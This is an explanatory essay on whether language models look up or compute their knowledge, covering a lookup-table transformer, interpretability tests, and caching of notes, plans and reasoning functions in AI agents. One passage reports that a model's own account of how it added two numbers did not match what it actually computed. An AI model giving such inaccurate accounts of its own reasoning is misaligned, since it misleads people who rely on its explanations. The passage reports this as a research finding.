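In *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), Cheng, Tian and colleagues, most of whom work at the Chinese AI company DeepSeek, gave a transformer a lookup table. They argue that ordinary transformers waste layers rebuilding things they could look up. In an earlier study that they cite, a model processing "Diana, Princess of Wales" represented "Wales" as a country in the first few layers, then as part of a royal title, and as Diana only in the sixth layer.

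The Engram module uses the last two or three tokens as its key. It first treats variants such as "Apple" and "apple" as the same token, which shrinks the vocabulary by 23%. A fixed formula then converts the key into row numbers in several large tables, and the module joins those rows into one list of numbers. The tables have far fewer rows than there are possible phrases, so unrelated phrases sometimes share a row. Using several tables makes it unlikely that two phrases will share every row.

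The network multiplies the result by a gate, a number between 0 and 1, before adding it to its other calculations. The gate depends on how well the retrieved numbers fit the current context, so an entry that conflicts with the context has little effect. In the team's examples, the gate was high at the end of phrases such as "Alexander the Great" and "By the way".

The gate takes little computation to check whether a stored entry is relevant, but it doesn't check whether the entry is true. If the table associates a company with a chief executive who has since left, the entry will still fit a sentence about the company.

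Cheng and colleagues then tested how large the table should be. They used mixture-of-experts models, which use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, and divided the idle parameters between the table and the rest of the network. The best share for the table was 20–25%, which reduced the prediction error from 1.7248 to 1.7109 in the larger of two experiments. A table with about 60% of the idle parameters was no better than no table, and larger shares were worse. The table can't replace computation because its key contains only the last few tokens. It can have an entry for "Princess of Wales" but not for a question whose answer depends on something 50 words earlier.

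With 27 billion parameters, the model with a table scored 3.4 points higher on a broad test of knowledge than an ordinary model of the same size and computation per token, and 5.0 points higher on a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Cheng and colleagues attribute these gains to lookup freeing the early layers for other work. In support, they found that the fifth layer of their model most closely resembled about the twelfth layer of the ordinary one.

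They also switched the table off in the finished model. The model then kept 29–44% of its original performance on tests of factual knowledge, but 81–93% on reading comprehension, where the passage contains the answer. They caution that some of the drop may come from the unfamiliar condition, because the model had never run without its table in training. The drop also shows only where this model keeps its facts, since the ordinary model, which had no table, scored within a few points of the model with the table on the knowledge test.

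A released model soon used the design. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 196 billion parameters in Engram tables and 552 billion in the rest of the network, so the tables make up about 26% of the total. *Let the Gate Decide* (2026) studies the same kind of layer in that model and in one from the Qwen family.

Since the key depends only on the text, a computer can fetch the rows before the network uses them. Keeping a table of 100 billion parameters in cheaper, slower memory reduced speed by at most 2.8%. A few phrases account for most lookups, so Cheng and colleagues suggest keeping those rows in faster memory, which would be a cache in the ordinary sense.

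### Telling retrieval from derivation

Each of the main methods can mislead in its own way.

| Method | Sign of derivation | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Keep some combinations out of training | The network answers them correctly | Lucky guesses, and retrieval on other questions |
| Read the internal state | The intermediate answer appears | The network may not use it |
| Change the internal state | The final answer changes to match | Other routes to the same answer |
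| Edit a stored fact | Implied answers change too | Further copies of the fact |

Keeping combinations out of training works best when researchers build the training set themselves. Suppose they hold back 40,000 of the 400,000 two-step facts about the 1,000 people. A pure lookup table would have no entry for them. But if one dentist treats 30% of the group, a network that always gives that dentist's name for questions about dentists will get 30% of those right without identifying anyone's mother, so the researchers need to compare its score with the score from such guessing. With a commercial model, they usually can't search all the training text, so they can only exclude from the test combinations that probably appeared in it.

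Even a perfect score on new combinations doesn't show how the network answers familiar ones, because it may work out answers it has never seen but retrieve those it has seen many times.

Changing the internal state gives more direct evidence, but a negative result is hard to interpret. If researchers suppress "Texas" and the model still outputs "Austin", the direct path from "Dallas" may have been enough, even though the model normally also uses the path through "Texas". A positive result can also mislead if the change puts the network into a state that no real text would produce. Lindsey and colleagues had to activate the replacement features more strongly in some cases where the new place wasn't a US state. They suggest that these features fit less naturally into the calculation.

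Asking a model how it reached an answer doesn't reveal much about what it did. When Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59, it said it had added the ones and carried the 1, as taught in school, but Lindsey and colleagues found that it had computed the sum differently.

### Stored patterns or real computation

Two sets of features worked on the sum in parallel. One estimated it at somewhere near 92. The other worked like a small lookup table, in which a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 gives a number ending in 5, so the only answer that fit both was 95.

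People who think that language models mostly store patterns can point to that table. The model had memorized which last digits go together and combined this with an estimate, and neither part looks like a general method for addition. They can also point to facts that models can use in only one direction, the large gap between countries and years, and the need for training data, which multiplies with each extra step. They can argue that a system that had learned to reason over its facts wouldn't need so many examples of each kind of combination.

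The other reading is that the model stores small parts and computes with them, much as someone who knows the multiplication table can do long multiplication. This requires little storage, since there are only 100 ordered pairs of last digits, compared with 8,100 ordered pairs of two-digit numbers. Lindsey and colleagues also found the feature for 6 and 9 active on a reference to volume 36 of a journal that began in 1960. To predict the year, the model had to add 36 to 1959, although the text contained no sum. The switch from Austin to Sacramento also fits this reading, as do the answers Wang's network gave for combinations it had never seen.

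The second reading has better support in the cases researchers have traced in detail, but those cases are few and mostly short. The evidence for stored patterns is strongest where a question needs a fact in an unusual direction or position. Both readings allow stored parts, so they differ mainly over how freely a network can recombine them. Wang's set-aside facts test this well, because the network had learned all of them and had learned how to combine facts, but still couldn't combine these.

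## AI agents that save their reasoning for reuse

Engineers also give language models stores of information outside the network, in files or databases. Many of these stores serve AI agents, programs in which a language model plans and carries out a task over several steps. Such a store is literally a cache, and we can inspect its keys, its entries and the rule that decides what counts as a match. The systems' own designers reported all the performance figures in this section.

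### Notes written before the questions arrive

A language model usually starts work on a document when someone asks about it, and repeats much of that work for the next question. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025), in *Sleep-time Compute*, had models study the document beforehand, while they would otherwise be idle. If c is the document and q a later question, then

notes = S(c), answer = T(q, notes).

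S is a prompt that tells the model to predict questions and draw conclusions that might help answer them. The model can rewrite its notes up to ten times. T is the same model answering the question from those notes instead of the document.

One test passage lists the toys that Sofia gets out for her brother. There are 33 blocks, 5 stuffed animals, twice as many action figures as blocks and animals combined, 12 crayons, 9 pages of 13 stickers, and 28 stacking rings. A new tube of bouncy balls brings the total to 320. A model could work out in advance that there are 76 action figures and 117 stickers, and that everything except the balls comes to 271, so the tube holds 49 balls. If someone then asks about the stickers or the balls, the model only has to look up the answer in its notes.

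Lin and colleagues split school-level and competition maths problems into a passage and a final question. When models had notes on the passage prepared before the question arrived, they needed only about a fifth as many tokens afterwards to reach the same accuracy. More preparation raised accuracy by up to 13% on the school problems and 18% on the competition problems. But when models could write at length after seeing a school problem's question, they did slightly better without notes. The researchers suspect that irrelevant notes distracted the models.

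The instructions may also have mattered. For short answers, the prompt instructed the model not to recompute anything already in the notes. For the longest answers, it required the model to recompute every number before using it, so the notes could save little work.

Preparation also uses tokens. Lin and colleagues gave a token written while the user waits ten times the weight of one written in advance. With ten questions per passage, preparation then cut the average weighted token count per question by a factor of up to 2.5. The number of questions matters. Suppose, for illustration, that the notes take 20,000 tokens and reduce the tokens needed for each answer from 1,000 to 200.

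| Questions | Cost without notes | Cost with notes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,000 | 22,000 |
| 3 | 30,000 | 26,000 |
| 10 | 100,000 | 40,000 |

If all tokens cost the same, the notes would save money only from the 26th question.

Notes helped most when the question was easy to predict from the passage. One passage describes two people walking to a grocery store, but the question adds that they have already wasted 48 minutes getting coffee, which a model can't predict from the passage. In a test on 33 software changes, notes reduced the tokens needed by a factor of about 1.5 when the agent had few steps available, but the agent did better without notes when it had many steps. That test measured only whether agents changed the right files, not whether their code worked.

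### Plans filed under a keyword

Two requests can need the same plan but have different answers. For example, an agent follows the same steps to average the numbers in any document. *Agentic Plan Caching* (Zhang, Wornow and colleagues, 2025) therefore stores plans instead of answers.

A small language model reduces the request to a keyword, such as "mean calculation", and the system looks for a stored plan with exactly that keyword. If there is none, a large model makes a plan. If the agent then succeeds at the task, the system removes the wordy reasoning, names and numbers from the record and saves the rest as a template. When a later request produces the same keyword, a smaller model fills in the template with the new task's details, so the large model isn't needed.

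By design, the keyword leaves out facts that the answer depends on, such as which company a question is about. This is safe if the plan doesn't depend on those facts and the smaller model puts them back correctly. Zhang and colleagues also tried matching whole requests by similarity, but this produced more false matches. They attribute this to details such as company names being weighted too heavily.

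Across five sets of tasks, stored plans halved the cost on average and kept about 97% of the accuracy of always using the large planner. On GAIA, a varied set of tasks for AI assistants, the cost fell from $69.02 to $16.27 and accuracy from 37.6% to 37.0%. Few GAIA requests shared a keyword, and the agent saved money mainly by reusing plans when it had to revise its approach partway through a task.

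Zhang and colleagues then varied the size of the store and the matching rule on questions about company finances.

| Matching rule | Hits | Cost | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same keyword, room for one plan | 2% | $3.97 | 92.0% |
| Same keyword, room for 100 plans | 46% | $1.86 | 85.5% |
| Keywords more than 80% similar | 54% | $1.15 | 83.0% |
| Keywords more than 60% similar | 64% | $0.93 | 77.0% |

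Reported accuracy was about the same on hits and misses. But even exact matches seem to have done some harm, since accuracy fell by 6.5 percentage points in the first two rows as hits became common. Even with a suitable template, the smaller model may make mistakes that the large one would avoid.

Loosening the match from identical keywords to 60% similarity reduced accuracy more, giving 18 more hits per 100 questions but 8.5 fewer correct answers. If the extra hits caused the whole drop, nearly half of them turned a right answer into a wrong one. This is a rough estimate from a small test, but it illustrates how a cache that matches by similarity can change an agent's answers, since questions with similar keywords may need different plans.

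### Reasoning turned into functions

Belcak, Heinrich and colleagues (2026), in *CPU-ARC*, stored reasoning as computer code. They build each entry as follows:

1. A large model solves a problem and writes out its reasoning.
2. A builder model splits the reasoning into steps and identifies which parts of the question could vary.
3. The builder writes a function for each step and revises it until its results agree with the reasoning and the final answer is correct.
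4. The system files the main function under the original question and under a general template of it.

The system compares the meaning of each new question with the meanings of the stored questions. If the best match is close enough, a small model picks out the values in the new question and the stored function computes the answer. Otherwise the question goes to the large model.

For example, the large model may have worked out that 196 has 9 positive divisors, since 196 = 2² × 7² and (2 + 1)(2 + 1) = 9. The stored function can apply the same method to 144, which is 2⁴ × 3² and so has (4 + 1)(2 + 1) = 15 divisors. Soar generalized its chunks in a similar way.

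Across eight sets of maths and science problems, asking the large model cost 16 to 291 times as much as running a stored function. Building an entry cost 12 to 84 times as much as solving the problem once, so an entry recovered its cost after about 13 uses for the competition problems, which are expensive to solve, and about 90 for the school problems.

The stored functions were at least as accurate as the large model on seven of the eight sets. On one set of competition problems from 2025, they got 93.3% right, compared with 83.3% for the large model. Belcak and colleagues attribute this to the large model's slips in arithmetic and logic, which code avoids. But the comparison favours the functions, because the builder had already checked them against the correct answers to the test problems.

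In a harder test that changed both the wording and the values, the functions produced correct answers to between 90.8% and 96.4% of the questions. The researchers designed the new questions so that the stored reasoning would still apply, so the test doesn't measure how often the system uses a function on a question it doesn't fit. They report no rate for that error.

### Similar questions with different answers

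Suppose one system has saved the answer 9 to "How many positive whole-number divisors does 196 have?", and another has saved the function. Both treat each question below as a match. The first two questions come from Belcak and colleagues, and the third is invented.

| New question | Right answer | Saved answer | Saved function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find how many positive integers evenly divide 196. | 9 | 9 | 9 |
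| How many positive whole-number divisors does 144 have? | 15 | 9 | 15 |
| How many positive even divisors does 196 have? | 6 | 9 | 9 |

Similar wording is a poor guide to whether a saved answer still applies. The question about 144 differs from the original by a single number but has a different answer, while the first question in the table shares far fewer words with the original and has the same answer. The function handles 144 because the number is a variable. It fails on the third question because the builder did not account for the word "even".

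One function that Belcak and colleagues print has this weakness. The original question asks for the pressure of 10 moles of ethane in 4.86 litres at 27°C, assuming a perfect gas. The function applies the perfect-gas law and returns 50.65 atmospheres. It also takes the gas law named in the question as an input, but uses it only in its explanation. If the question specified the van der Waals equation, which allows for the size of the molecules and the attraction between them, the right answer would be about 35 atmospheres. The function would still return 50.65, with an explanation that it had used the van der Waals law.

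Another printed function does record when its conclusion holds. It gives zero for the work done by a gas heated at a fixed volume, and no number if the volume can change. But it checks this by searching a description of the volume for words such as "fixed" or "constant", so it would also accept "not constant".

A reader can find and correct such mistakes in the code, which is much harder when a fact is spread through a network's parameters. Functions can also share parts. The gas function converts Celsius to kelvin by calling a separate function that adds 273 instead of the more exact 273.15. Correcting that function would fix the conversion in every function that calls it, though a new mistake there would affect all of them too.

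### When several agents share a document

Agents that work together often share a document, such as a plan, and any of them may change it. A simple way to keep them up to date is to send each agent the whole document at every step. With five agents, 50 steps and a document of 8,192 tokens, this takes 2,048,000 tokens, even if the document hardly changes.

Parakhin (2026), in *Token Coherence*, borrows a method from computer processors, whose cores keep their own copies of data from a shared memory. To change a shared document, an agent must get permission from a central service, which grants it to only one agent at a time and marks the other agents' copies as invalid. When an agent next needs the document, it uses its own copy unless that copy is invalid, in which case it fetches the new version.

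Let n be the number of agents, S the number of steps and W the number of changes. Sending the document to everyone at every step takes nS transmissions. With invalidation, each agent fetches it at most once at the start and once after each change, which makes n(1 + W). Parakhin uses a more cautious limit, n(n + W), which guarantees that

share of tokens saved ≥ 1 − (n + W)/S.

This is 85% with four agents, 40 steps and two changes. In Parakhin's simulations, the saving was 95.0% with about two changes per document and 84.2% with about 20.

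Much of that saving would occur without invalidation. The simulation had three documents, and at each step an agent had a 75% chance of using one of them. The comparison system sent all three to every agent at every step. Agents that kept no copies and fetched a document whenever they needed one would use 0.75/3, or 25%, of the tokens. Compared with those agents, invalidation saved about 80% when changes were rare and just over a third when they were frequent.

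Parakhin acknowledges that the formal match between agents and processors covers only settled states, when no message is in transit. While a message is in transit, an agent may keep using a copy that another agent has just made out of date. Processors have extra states for these moments, but Parakhin has not worked out the equivalent for agents. The method also has no benefit if an agent's prompt always contains the full document, because there is no fetch to avoid.

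The service withdraws an agent's permission to write after 30 seconds by default, so that an agent that crashes can't block the others. But language models can be slow, and in tests on overloaded machines the service sometimes cancelled good changes before the model had finished writing them. Parakhin considers the simulation the most important limitation, since real agents probably don't choose documents at random.

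Even a perfect version of this system would invalidate only copies of the document, not the conclusions that agents had drawn from it. Suppose an agent reads that a project has $10,000 left and writes in its notes, "We can afford the second test." Another agent then cuts the budget to $6,000. The service marks the first agent's copy of the budget as invalid but leaves the note unchanged.

The agent could save the document's version number with the note and reconsider the note whenever the number changed, but then even a spelling correction would make it reconsider. If the second test costs $8,000, a better record would be "We can afford the second test as long as at least $8,000 is left." The agent could check that condition against the new budget without repeating the rest of its reasoning.

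Updating conclusions automatically can also produce errors. Sharafi and Shahbazi tested logical reasoners, which are programs that work out what follows from a set of facts. Some of them can update earlier results instead of starting again. Five reasoners gave identical results when they worked normally, but the updating modes that the researchers could test gave some wrong answers after facts were removed. An agent that relied on such updates would occasionally need to rework some conclusions from scratch to catch these errors.
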